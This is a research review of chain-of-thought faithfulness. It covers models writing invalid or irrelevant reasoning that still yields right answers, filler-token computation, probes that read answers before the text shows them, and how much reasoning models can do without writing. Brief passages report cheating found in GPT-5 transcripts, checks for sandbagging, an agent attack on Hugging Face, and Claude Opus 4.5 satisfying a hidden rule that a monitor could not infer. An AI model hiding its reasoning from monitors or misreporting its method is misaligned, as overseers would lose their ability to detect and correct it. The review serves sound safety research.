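*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) collected step-by-step answers from ten models to questions about supplied passages, some from Wikipedia and others from exams such as the LSAT. Human annotators marked each step of 437 answers as faithful or unfaithful. Of the answers with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% were still right. This figure does not measure how often models take undeclared shortcuts in competition mathematics.

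*GRACE* counts a step as faithful if the supplied passage supports it or if it follows logically from the passage, whether or not it reflects the model's computation. Suppose a model remembers that a novelist was born in Leeds, uses this fact and says so. If the passage doesn't mention Leeds, the step is unfaithful in *GRACE*, though it may still accurately report where the answer came from. A model could also take an answer from memory and then copy out supporting sentences from the passage. The annotators would rate those steps as fully faithful, but the steps would mislead anyone who wanted to know the model's method.

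The 49.5% also shouldn't be read as a typical rate, because Pham and colleagues chose answers on which three automatic judges disagreed, to make the benchmark hard. Their result does support the more modest claim that checking the answer misses many bad steps in ordinary reading tasks as well as in mathematics.

They also trained three Qwen3 models with a reward for the answer alone. In the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy rose while the average faithfulness score of its steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. The score rose slightly in the 4-billion-parameter model and fell slightly in the 8-billion-parameter one, so answer-only rewards can make steps less faithful but did not do so consistently. Adding a reward for supported steps raised both accuracy and faithfulness in all three models.

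### Mistake or misreport?

An invalid step in a proof may be an honest mistake. A student who wrongly believes that one failed example settles the matter, and says so, has reasoned poorly but described that reasoning faithfully. Claude in its reasoning mode, for example, argued that a certain matrix has a non-zero determinant partly because the matrix itself is not all zeros. That inference is invalid in general, but nothing suggests that the model was hiding a guess. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out honest mistakes, and they suspect that Qwen 72B's high rate reflects incompetence.

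An invalid step can even be the real source of a right answer. One Putnam problem asks for the sum of 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all triples of whole numbers that can be the sides of a triangle. Claude began by summing over all triples, which involves the series 2 + 4 + 8 + …, and it gave this infinite series the value −2. It had used the formula r/(1 − r), which holds only for r between −1 and 1, with r = 2. The grader counted this as a shortcut, and by the standards of a written proof it is one. But applying the same formula to every part of the problem, and subtracting the triples that don't form triangles, gives

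−1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84 = 17/21

which is correct. There is a reason for this. If one replaces the 2 with a small number x, all the series converge and the formula is legitimate. The sum over triangles itself converges for any positive x below 3, so the resulting expression in x stays valid at x = 2, even though some of its parts have no ordinary meaning there. The model did not give this justification and may not have had it. Its calculation could nevertheless have produced the answer exactly as written, and then the account is faithful, although the proof is incomplete.

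Showing that a model misreported its method would require evidence that the answer came from somewhere other than the written argument, and showing that it knew it was guessing would require more. The most direct evidence of knowing would be a chain of thought in which the model writes that it can't prove a claim, followed by an answer that presents the claim as proved. The Putnam test could not count such an admission as a shortcut, because its last question excludes any solution that acknowledges the invalid deduction.

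The researchers also showed models their own solutions in a fresh conversation. Claude without its reasoning mode found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its solutions with confirmed shortcuts, and R1 did so in both of its own. The weaker models did worse, with Qwen 72B catching three of ten. The researchers conclude that the strongest models are aware of their errors. However, Claude also flagged 40 of its 56 other correct solutions. It was more discriminating about individual steps, flagging 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcuts and about 7% of all other steps. It is fairly clear, then, that Claude could recognise many of these shortcuts when asked to look for them, but this doesn't show that it recognised them while writing the solutions.

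Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether a solution was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the probe identified the correct one 95% of the time, and 79% of the time after only the first step. A classifier that saw only the text was right 59% of the time. The models rated their own confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for incorrect solutions and 4.87 for correct ones, so very little of this information appeared in what they wrote.

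Yuan and colleagues call this error awareness, but the probe might partly be detecting that a problem is hard, which could show in the network's activity before the model makes any error. They also tried four ways of using the signal to improve or change the model's output, including altering the internal activity directly, and all four failed. If the signal plays no part in what the model writes, it is weak evidence that the model knew something and concealed it.

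Such a probe learns to detect wrong solutions, and it may also work less well on flawed solutions that reach the right answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) uses probes to study how reasoning models evaluate an argument. The probes learned to separate valid from invalid reasoning in cases where valid reasoning came with a right answer and invalid reasoning with a wrong one. On invalid reasoning with a right answer, their accuracy fell below 50% for OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, worse than guessing. The right answer seems to make the network represent the bad argument as valid. If something similar happens when a model writes a proof, a model that has guessed correctly may have no internal signal that its proof has a gap. The result is also a reason to distrust automated graders, including the one in the Putnam test, which had the correct answer in its instructions.

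None of these studies provides convincing evidence. Researchers would need to study solutions that end in the right answer and find an internal signal that separates the steps the model can justify from those it cannot while the model is writing. They would also need to show that changing this signal changes how the model presents the step.

The Putnam rates also come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may take fewer shortcuts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that models are good at judging whether a proof is correct but much worse at justifying the verdict in detail. The gap is smaller for the best and largest models, whereas a 2024 study found that it grew with model size. Software that checks formal proofs rejects an unproved step whether or not the model knew it was unproved. For ordinary written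 proofs, a simple experiment would be to let models mark each claim as proved or conjectured, with no penalty for a conjecture. If Claude marked its claim about n ≥ 2 as a conjecture, that would be evidence that it can tell the difference between the two, and its "careful examination" would be much harder to excuse as a mistake.

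## Maze solvers that find the path after writing an invalid search

A program can check every step a model writes while solving a maze, as well as its final path, whereas in the Putnam study a person had to judge which steps counted as shortcuts. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write out a search of a maze before giving the path. The models sometimes gave the right path after writing an invalid search. Other models, trained to write searches that belonged to a different maze, found the path at least as often as the first models.

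### Searching a small grid

The written steps follow A* ("A star"), a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell it adds the number of steps from the start, g, to an estimate of the steps still to go, h:

f = g + h, with h = |x − x(goal)| + |y − y(goal)|

The estimate is the distance to the goal if there were no walls, so it is never too high. At each step, A* closes the open cell with the lowest f and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal. Here is a small invented grid with a start S, a goal G and one wall:

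```
y=2    .    .    .
y=1    .    .    .
y=0    S    #    G
      x=0  x=1  x=2
```

In the notation the researchers used, each operation gives a cell's coordinates, then g and h:

```
close 0 0 c0 c2    create 0 1 c1 c3
close 0 1 c1 c3    create 1 1 c2 c2    create 0 2 c2 c4
close 1 1 c2 c2    create 2 1 c3 c1    create 1 2 c3 c3
close 2 1 c3 c1    create 2 0 c4 c0    create 2 2 c4 c2
close 2 0 c4 c0
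```

The path goes up, right, right and down. A* never explores the top row, where f is 6, because a cell with an f of 4 is always available.

The checking program repeats these operations on its own two lists. A record fails if it adds a wall or a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, closes a cell that isn't open or doesn't have the lowest f, or never closes the goal. If the third line above closed (0, 2) instead of (1, 1), the record would fail even if the path at the end were right.

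### Right paths after invalid records

Stechly and colleagues used the design of a small Qwen model, reduced to about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started it from random weights, so it had never seen human language, and trained it on 50,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells, each with its A* record and shortest path. Wilson's algorithm generated all of these mazes, none of which contains a loop. The test used 1,000 new mazes of this type and 1,000 from each of four other generation procedures. A path counted as correct if it reached the goal without crossing a wall.

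Researchers trained one model on paths alone, one on paths with the correct A* search records, and one on each maze's correct path with the A* record of a different maze.

| Test mazes | Paths only: right | Correct records: right | Correct records: valid among right | Swapped records: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (familiar) | 4.0% | 50.1% | 95.2% | 51.6% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 2.1% | 49.7% | 96.2% | 51.9% |
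| Depth-first (long corridors) | 2.8% | 30.8% | 82.1% | 41.7% |
| Drunkard's walk (caves with loops) | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.2% |

On familiar mazes, the model trained on correct records wrote an invalid search before about 1 in 20 of its correct paths. On the caves, which were unlike its training mazes, it did so before 24 of 25. The second rate is imprecise because the sample is small, but a correct path was clearly much weaker evidence of a valid search on the caves than on familiar mazes.

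The checker marks an entire record invalid, however long, if it contains one bad operation. When the researchers later broke the errors down, the most common was an entry the checker couldn't parse. A model that garbles one cell and then gives the right path may still have used the rest of its search. The opposite mismatch occurred in about 8% of one model's responses, where the search broke no rule but the path didn't agree with it.

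The program also compares the record with A*, not with the network's computation, so even a valid record could be unfaithful.

### Searches of the wrong maze

The model trained on swapped records never wrote a search that was valid for the maze in the prompt. It still found slightly more paths than the model trained on correct records, and about ten times as many in the caves. Its written searches are fabrications, because they describe exploring cells that may be walls in the maze it has to solve.

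Training on mazes with randomly placed walls gave the same result. On new mazes of that type, the model trained on swapped records found 89.1% of the paths, while the one trained on correct records found 56.2%. Repeating the training starting from different random weights reduced the gap, but the model trained on swapped records was still ahead on all five types of maze.

Writing a search clearly did something, since the model trained on paths alone almost always failed. Stechly and colleagues speculate that the record acts as a "prompt augmentation". For a task T, there may be some extra text PA that makes a right solution more likely:

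P(right solution, given T + PA) > P(right solution, given T)

This formula doesn't require people to be able to read PA. A model could learn to produce text that helps it, whether or not the text describes a method.

Correct records may also have a disadvantage on unfamiliar mazes. If a model has learned to take the path from its search, an error in the search will spoil the path, whereas a model trained on swapped records has learned not to rely on the search. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, report a result consistent with this explanation. They gave a model trained on Wilson mazes 100 grids with nothing between start and goal. It solved five, and many of its records ran past the limit of 32,000 tokens. A search that opened and closed all 900 cells once would need only about 9,000 tokens, at five per operation. Palod and colleagues conclude that a long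 record indicates an unfamiliar problem more than a hard one. If correct records do have this disadvantage, the poor results in the caves come partly from the model relying on its record, which would mean that the record affects the path.

### What outcome training did to the records

All of these models learned by imitating examples. In the 2026 version of the paper, Stechly and colleagues added outcome training with GRPO, the method DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero. They compared the same models before and after this training, which was not possible in the hint and Putnam studies.

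The models found more paths, but their search records did not consistently improve. The share of responses with a valid record rose from 42.6% to 47.8% for a model trained on Wilson mazes. For a model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, the share rose slightly, then fell from 41.8% to 32.8%. The second model's records became easier to parse, but the share whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't open rose from about 20% to 40%.

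The researchers also started from models that had seen a mixture of correct and swapped records. On Wilson mazes, outcome training had these effects:

| Swapped share of training records | Right paths | Valid records among right paths |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| Half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

In the last row, correct paths with a valid search record fell from 18% of all responses to 12%, while correct paths with an invalid one rose from 42% to 79%. All of the improvement came from responses with invalid records, whereas in the first row it came from responses with valid records. Stechly and colleagues say that validity fell in most cases, which is true of the other two mixtures but not of the one in the first row. The results are consistent with a reward that depends only on the path, which can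 reinforce either kind of record.

### Dots in place of reasoning

If a search of the wrong maze can help, the benefit may come from the extra forward passes rather than the words. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the reasoning with a row of dots.

One task used by Pfau and colleagues, 3SUM, asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items do, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. A written solution can list the sum of every pair and look for a third item that brings it to zero. Pfau and colleagues trained a network of 34 million parameters on a mixture of such solutions and examples with dots in place of the solution. On lists of 12 items, the network was right every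 time with dots. A network trained to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, which is close to chance for this data.

The dots help because the network performs a forward pass at each one. It can add a different pair at each dot, and a later layer can check each sum against the rest of the list. The pass that produces the answer can then read the results from all the dots. When Pfau and colleagues froze most of the trained network and let it use fewer dots, its accuracy fell, so computation at the dots was helping it solve the problem.

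This only works for calculations that can run in parallel. Unlike a written number, a dot cannot carry a late layer's result back to an early one, so adding dots lets the network do more calculations at once but not a longer series of dependent steps. Networks also had difficulty learning to use the dots. Those trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% accuracy, no better than answering immediately. Training on worked solutions in which each step depended on the one before failed to teach the use of dots in eight of nine runs.

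In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, benefit from meaningless text placed between a question and its answer, without any special training. The text was either dots or a count ("1 2 3 4 5"). Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from dots in earlier tests, which in 2024 suggested that only specially trained networks could benefit. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. The gains were smaller on other tasks, and another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

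Brauer and colleagues could also read much of the hidden calculation. They translated the network's internal state at each dot into the tokens it most resembled, and had a language model pick out the likely intermediate values. This recovered the right values in 82% to 94% of cases. To check that the answer depended on what the network stored at the dots, they inserted those states from one question into another. In the best-documented case, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the network's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the network gave it as its answer 13% of the time.

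They also compared the dots with written reasoning on the systems of equations. In written reasoning, each value appeared inside DeepSeek V3 just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the same order as they form across the layers when the model answers immediately, but they were spread over many positions. A model can therefore use the same number of tokens differently depending on whether they have content, and text can help a model without describing how it helps.

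### Should anyone read the text as reasoning?

Stechly and colleagues conclude that intermediate text can improve the answer without meaning anything to a reader. They don't claim it is always meaningless, but they think any meaning may be a coincidence, with the text resembling reasoning because the training data did. They consider it unwise to rely on such text for monitoring in safety-critical work, and would rather have an independent system check the solutions. The same group argues in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that calling the text "thinking" is misleading.

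In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group, compared the way the text helps to mumbling to jog one's memory, where almost any related words will do if they bring back something useful. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed in the same article, saying that the company's model reasons as a human would and that anyone can look at its published chain of thought for a recent mathematical proof. But OpenAI had published a rewritten summary, so readers cannot tell from it whether the original text described the computation.

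*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between these. It treats reasoning tokens as a way to carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and recommends against interpreting them by their English meaning. On this view, the text can be essential to the answer and still mislead a reader. This view fits models that use their text but make mistakes in it. It fits the swapped records less well, because a search of an unrelated maze contains no useful state for a reader or a model. The network may still store something useful at the same positions, as it does with dots.

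The maze experiments also cannot show whether a model that plans to cheat would mention the plan where a monitor could read it, because the vocabulary of search operations has no words for such a plan.

### Would a large model behave the same way?

Stechly and colleagues trained these models only on searches of the wrong maze, so the models naturally wrote irrelevant searches too. Their result shows that useful text can be unrelated to the problem, but not that it usually is. R1, by contrast, was built from a network trained on a vast amount of human writing, in which the steps of an argument mostly concern the problem at hand. Researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings about smaller models may not apply to the newest ones.

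The researchers' own test on a larger model supports the objection more than they suggest. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text, on searches written in English sentences:

| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
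| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Training on paths alone raised the model's score on Wilson mazes far above the 1.3% it had before fine-tuning. The researchers point out that training on swapped records did the same, but that improvement came from the paths. Swapped records added nothing on four of the five maze types and made results worse on the caves. Correct records helped on depth-first mazes, where every correct path followed a valid search. The researchers note that the model may have seen mazes in its earlier training. This is also only one model and one task. Still, the small networks' most surprising result, that irrelevant records help, largely disappeared.

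In a follow-up from the same group, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 124 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems about, for example, the number of organs in a salt marsh. A program can determine which quantities each step should use. When trained on correct solutions, the network correctly answered 58% of the hardest problems, which were longer than any in its training, but 31.6% of those correct answers followed an invalid solution. More than half of the invalid solutions had no arithmetic errors and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. In one of the researchers' examples, a step could add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands. Both numbers are 21, so the answer would be the same, and checking only the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

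Training on swapped solutions worked much less well here than in the mazes. The network still solved 82% of problems of familiar length, but most of those problems were short, and the irrelevant text did not help it with long calculations. At 15 operations it was right 20% of the time, compared with 99% for the network trained on correct solutions. On longer problems it did barely better than a program that always answers 0, which would score about 15%.

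Lightly shuffled solutions gave a different result. At a shuffling rate of 10%, none of the network's solutions passed the check, but its accuracy on the hardest problems was 60%, about the same as with correct solutions. At a rate of 30%, accuracy fell to 28%. A solution can therefore fail the formal check and still contain most of what the network needs to reach the right answer. Counting invalid records, as both studies do, overstates how often the text is meaningless. Puduppully and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion than the maze paper does. They say that an invalid solution does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network, and that they did not measure faithfulness.

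Some concerns about large models remain despite this objection. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which are large and learned from human language, can still calculate while writing text that has no content. But the tasks on which irrelevant text did no harm seem to be ones a network can manage without a written record. Qwen3-8B solved nearly all the Wilson mazes after training on paths alone, and the word problems that models still solved despite swapped solutions were mostly short. Models have much less scope to write meaningless text when a problem requires a long chain of dependent steps.

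## Problems too hard to solve without writing the reasoning down

Suppose the question about the temple-mound builders came with a note that gave a calculation for finding the answer instead of naming it. The calculation starts with 6, squares it, adds 5, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on each result until there are eight results. Dividing the last one by 4 leaves a remainder of 0 for (A), 1 for (B), 2 for (C) or 3 for (D). The results are 41, 70, 57, 22, 85, 59, 52 and 83, so the answer is (D). Each number depends on the one before, and there is no obvious way to skip ahead. A model that uses this invented hint will therefore probably have to write out most of the numbers, which would show readers that it used the hint.

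METR's *Progress Report* (2025) summarises a study of clues that models can't use without working them out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, chose questions that the models couldn't feasibly answer without a clue, so a right answer was good evidence that the model had used one. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue. Models often didn't mention simple clues, which they can use without writing anything.

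Such a text isn't necessarily faithful. A model could write the eight numbers, which would alert a monitor, and then misdescribe its method by giving invented archaeological reasons for choosing (D). The result also covers only clues that a model needs to work out in writing, and a more capable model may need to write less.

METR has also relied on chains of thought in practice. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, though that doesn't show how many it missed. Ryan Greenblatt led Redwood Research's investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly undermined the investigation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how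 AI thinks*.

### How much fits between two tokens

Korbak and colleagues argued that a transformer has to use its text to carry out a long enough series of dependent steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument quantitative. It defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that the model can perform between two points that people can read. A simple operation combines two numbers, such as by adding them, or applies a function to one number.

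Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a threshold function, which takes 2 operations in a row. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel, adds the products in pairs over two rounds and applies the threshold, which takes 4. The output needs the same multiplication and two rounds of addition, which takes 3. The total depth is 9, although the network performs many more operations than that, because many of them run in parallel.

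For the largest Gemma 3 model, which Google released with 27 billion parameters, the depth for a text of T tokens is at most:

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

At the model's maximum text length, the longest chain of operations in one forward pass is 11,662. Doubling the length adds only 20, because a forward pass processes all its tokens in parallel. But each token the model writes starts a new pass, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow a chain of up to about 11.7 million operations.

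These are upper limits, and models may use only a small part of them. A network whose theoretical depth is in the thousands can fail at a question that takes two consecutive steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested trained networks with up to 8 billion parameters on a question that required them to follow one link and then retrieve a birth year. When the question came with no background text, every network except the largest transformers scored within five percentage points of the one-third accuracy expected from guessing.

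The definition also works only if people can read the tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is likely as long as models learn to write mostly by imitating people. They warn that the text may become harder to interpret if developers greatly expand training that rewards solving difficult problems. The depth would then have to include everything the model does between the question and the answer.

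### Planting an error

The theory explains why some problems need written reasoning, but not which ones. Researchers can find out by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) credits Lanham and colleagues with introducing two such tests in 2023: cutting the reasoning short and removing a step. Both test whether the model needs the missing text.

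If paraphrasing a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the model was relying on something other than the meaning of that reasoning. Inserting an error into the reasoning tests whether the model follows the written steps even when they are wrong.

Jia and Mu inserted errors into solutions of at least three steps that had led to right answers. They changed one step, for example by turning a 2 into a 7 or adding a statement such as "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus", then deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. They didn't ask for the answer in a new turn because the model could then have solved the question afresh.

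They used school word problems, MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The last three columns of this table give the share of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer:

| Questions | Gemma's accuracy without errors | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
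| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

On the word problems, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite the error. The main comparison used changed numbers for the word problems and misleading statements for the other questions, so the kind of error could have explained the difference. To test this, Jia and Mu tried changed numbers on a multi-step arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, and Gemma followed them 64.5% of the time. Misleading statements on the word problems had little effect (6.5%). The size of the numerical errors hardly mattered.

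The harder a type of question was for Gemma, the more it followed the damaged text. But a question can be hard because it needs a long calculation or because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Among the MMLU subjects, Gemma followed errors least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in global facts (53.7%). Questions about global facts mainly test recall, and written working can't supply a statistic the model never learned. The model may instead follow a confident statement, much as it follows a professor's opinion in a hint experiment. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their measure mixes the difficulty of a task with the competence of the model. The multi-step arithmetic is better evidence that written working matters, because there the wrong number enters the calculation itself.

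The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are also uncertain. In a random sample, human annotators found that 24% of the continuations had followed the error, while the automatic labels put the figure at 44%. The annotators' figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for the word problems, so the three rates fall in the same order but the differences between them are smaller.

When the model still got the right answer, it had either corrected the error openly or passed over it. Jia and Mu couldn't reliably measure how often it did each. The judge classified 4.0% of these continuations as passing over the error under one set of instructions, and 89.2% under another.

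The small version of R1 rarely followed planted errors, but it may have read and rejected them. DeepSeek-AI trained it on solutions written by R1, which often rechecks its work, so it may have learned the same habit. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" is using the text, even though the error doesn't change its answer. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning had no effect. It is no evidence that the original reasoning misdescribed the model's method, because a model can describe its method correctly and still be able to find the answer without the description.

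### Finding the answer before the text gives it

Damaged text is unlike anything a model normally writes. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, left the reasoning of R1 and GPT-OSS-120B unchanged and tried to predict the final answer at each point in it. They compared three methods:

- A probe, trained on the model's internal activity, estimated which of four options the model would choose.
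- The model itself had to answer immediately, using only the reasoning so far.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same partial text and said which answer the model had settled on, or that it hadn't settled on one.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model's internal state contains the answer before the text shows it. On MMLU, which mainly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor became accurate later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three began near chance and improved gradually.

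To compare the two sets of questions, Boppana and colleagues measured how fast the accuracy of each method rose over the course of the reasoning:

performativity = average of | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 25% to 95%, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.70, and the performativity is the difference, 0.60. R1's performativity was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B's differed much less between the two benchmarks, at 0.435 and 0.227.

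One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On another MMLU question, about the output of a line of Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be correct in Python 2. R1 later wrote that the versions differ, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

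Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of text "performative", which may be too harsh when a model is checking an answer it already favours. A person can be almost sure of an answer and still go through the alternatives. The monitor's instructions also counted reasoning as undecided until the text indicated an answer. The clearest fault is that R1's text did not show how strongly its internal state already favoured one option.

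Expressions of doubt were more informative. The probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout 215 of 522 responses to MMLU questions. R1 reconsidered, backtracked or reported a sudden realisation in 2.0% of its steps in those responses, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. This makes a "wait" some evidence of real uncertainty. The researchers found no consistent order between such remarks and changes in the probe's prediction, so the timing of a "wait" is less reliable.

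They also used the probe to stop the reasoning early, once the probe's confidence reached 95%. This cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the later text was evidently not needed to get the answer right, although it may have corrected a few mistakes.

*Why2Speak* (2026) points out that a probe can be misleading if it reads the internal state late in the reasoning, because the activity there may contain information that the network has just copied from its own text. An accurate probe at that point doesn't show that the model had decided beforehand. For at least the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe in that study did no better than a classifier that saw only the text, and it became accurate only at the very end. The early predictions on MMLU don't have this problem, because R1 had written little or nothing for the probe to pick up.

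Whether a question needs written reasoning also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues tested R1 and smaller versions of it on MMLU. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. For the full 671-billion-parameter model, the probe was accurate almost from the start. A larger model may therefore write out the same kind of solution as a smaller one without needing to.

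### What dependence proves

If changing the written reasoning changes the answer, something in the text helped determine the answer. This is an advantage over an explanation written after the answer, but it doesn't show that the text is complete or that its words have their usual meaning.

Written reasoning can correctly report a model's intermediate results but misdescribe how the model calculated them. For example, a model might multiply two six-digit numbers by writing out the partial products and adding them in columns. If someone changes one of the products, the final answer will change too. But the text doesn't show how the network got each product, and where it says "carry the 1", the network may have combined an estimate of the result with its last digit.

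Text that affects the answer can also leave out important causes, as in the hint experiments. The text that helped the small maze solvers could even describe a different maze from the one they were solving.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure how much of a model's dependence on its text the written argument accounts for. For each step A, they identify the earlier steps S that are just enough to justify it. They then split the information that all the earlier steps provide about A, with the question held fixed:

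I(A; all earlier steps) = I(A; S) + I(A; the other earlier steps | S)

The first term is the dependence a reader would expect from the argument. The second is the extra dependence on steps that don't help justify A. Suppose a model works out that a shop sold 12 boxes at $25 each, but also writes that the total is probably 300. The second term increases if this remark makes the model more likely to write 300 than the multiplication alone would.

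Their measure of unfaithfulness is the second term's share of the total. When they applied it to final answers in mathematics and in questions that combine several facts, a higher share consistently went with greater uncertainty about the answer. The share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right, so checking answers would not reliably find solutions with undisclosed dependence. Because the measure holds the question fixed, it can't detect a hint in the prompt that influences every step.

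Researchers have begun to check the tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes work with tasks whose output shows which intermediate calculations the model must have done. Experimenters could compare the written reasoning with those calculations, whereas a changed answer gives them nothing definite to compare it with.

### What models can now solve without writing

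A model needs to write out its reasoning only if it can't solve the problem in its forward passes alone. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 leading models that had to answer without any written reasoning. After ten examples, Qwen3.5-397B correctly multiplied 90.6% of pairs of four-digit numbers, but it got almost no problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations right. This may be because a network can compute the parts of a multiplication in parallel, while each nested operation needs the result of the one inside it.

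Adding irrelevant text, such as a fixed list of animals, improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model and task. With this extra text, Claude Opus 4.5 could also make its output satisfy a hidden modular arithmetic rule without losing accuracy on its main task. A monitor could not infer the rule from the irrelevant text. Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that a model could evade a monitor this way while doing something harmful.

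They also don't attribute all of the benefit to extra calculation. In one experiment, accuracy still improved when the network couldn't use the question while processing the irrelevant text, so it can't have been working on the question during that text. They tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B by further training, but the benefit didn't last after training ended.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do considerably more without writing than its predecessor. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an informal comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. The instructions told both models to give the answer as their very first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The model has to identify the inventor from the name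 of a city's airport, and different versions make the city harder to identify:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra right | Sol right | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

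The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, because each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The drop to 20% is too large to be chance. The post estimates that Astra can manage four or five linked steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. It notes that Astra may sometimes reach the answer without taking every step internally. Many of the questions were newly written, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their answers. Neither model solved a cipher from a single example.

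*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider set of tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

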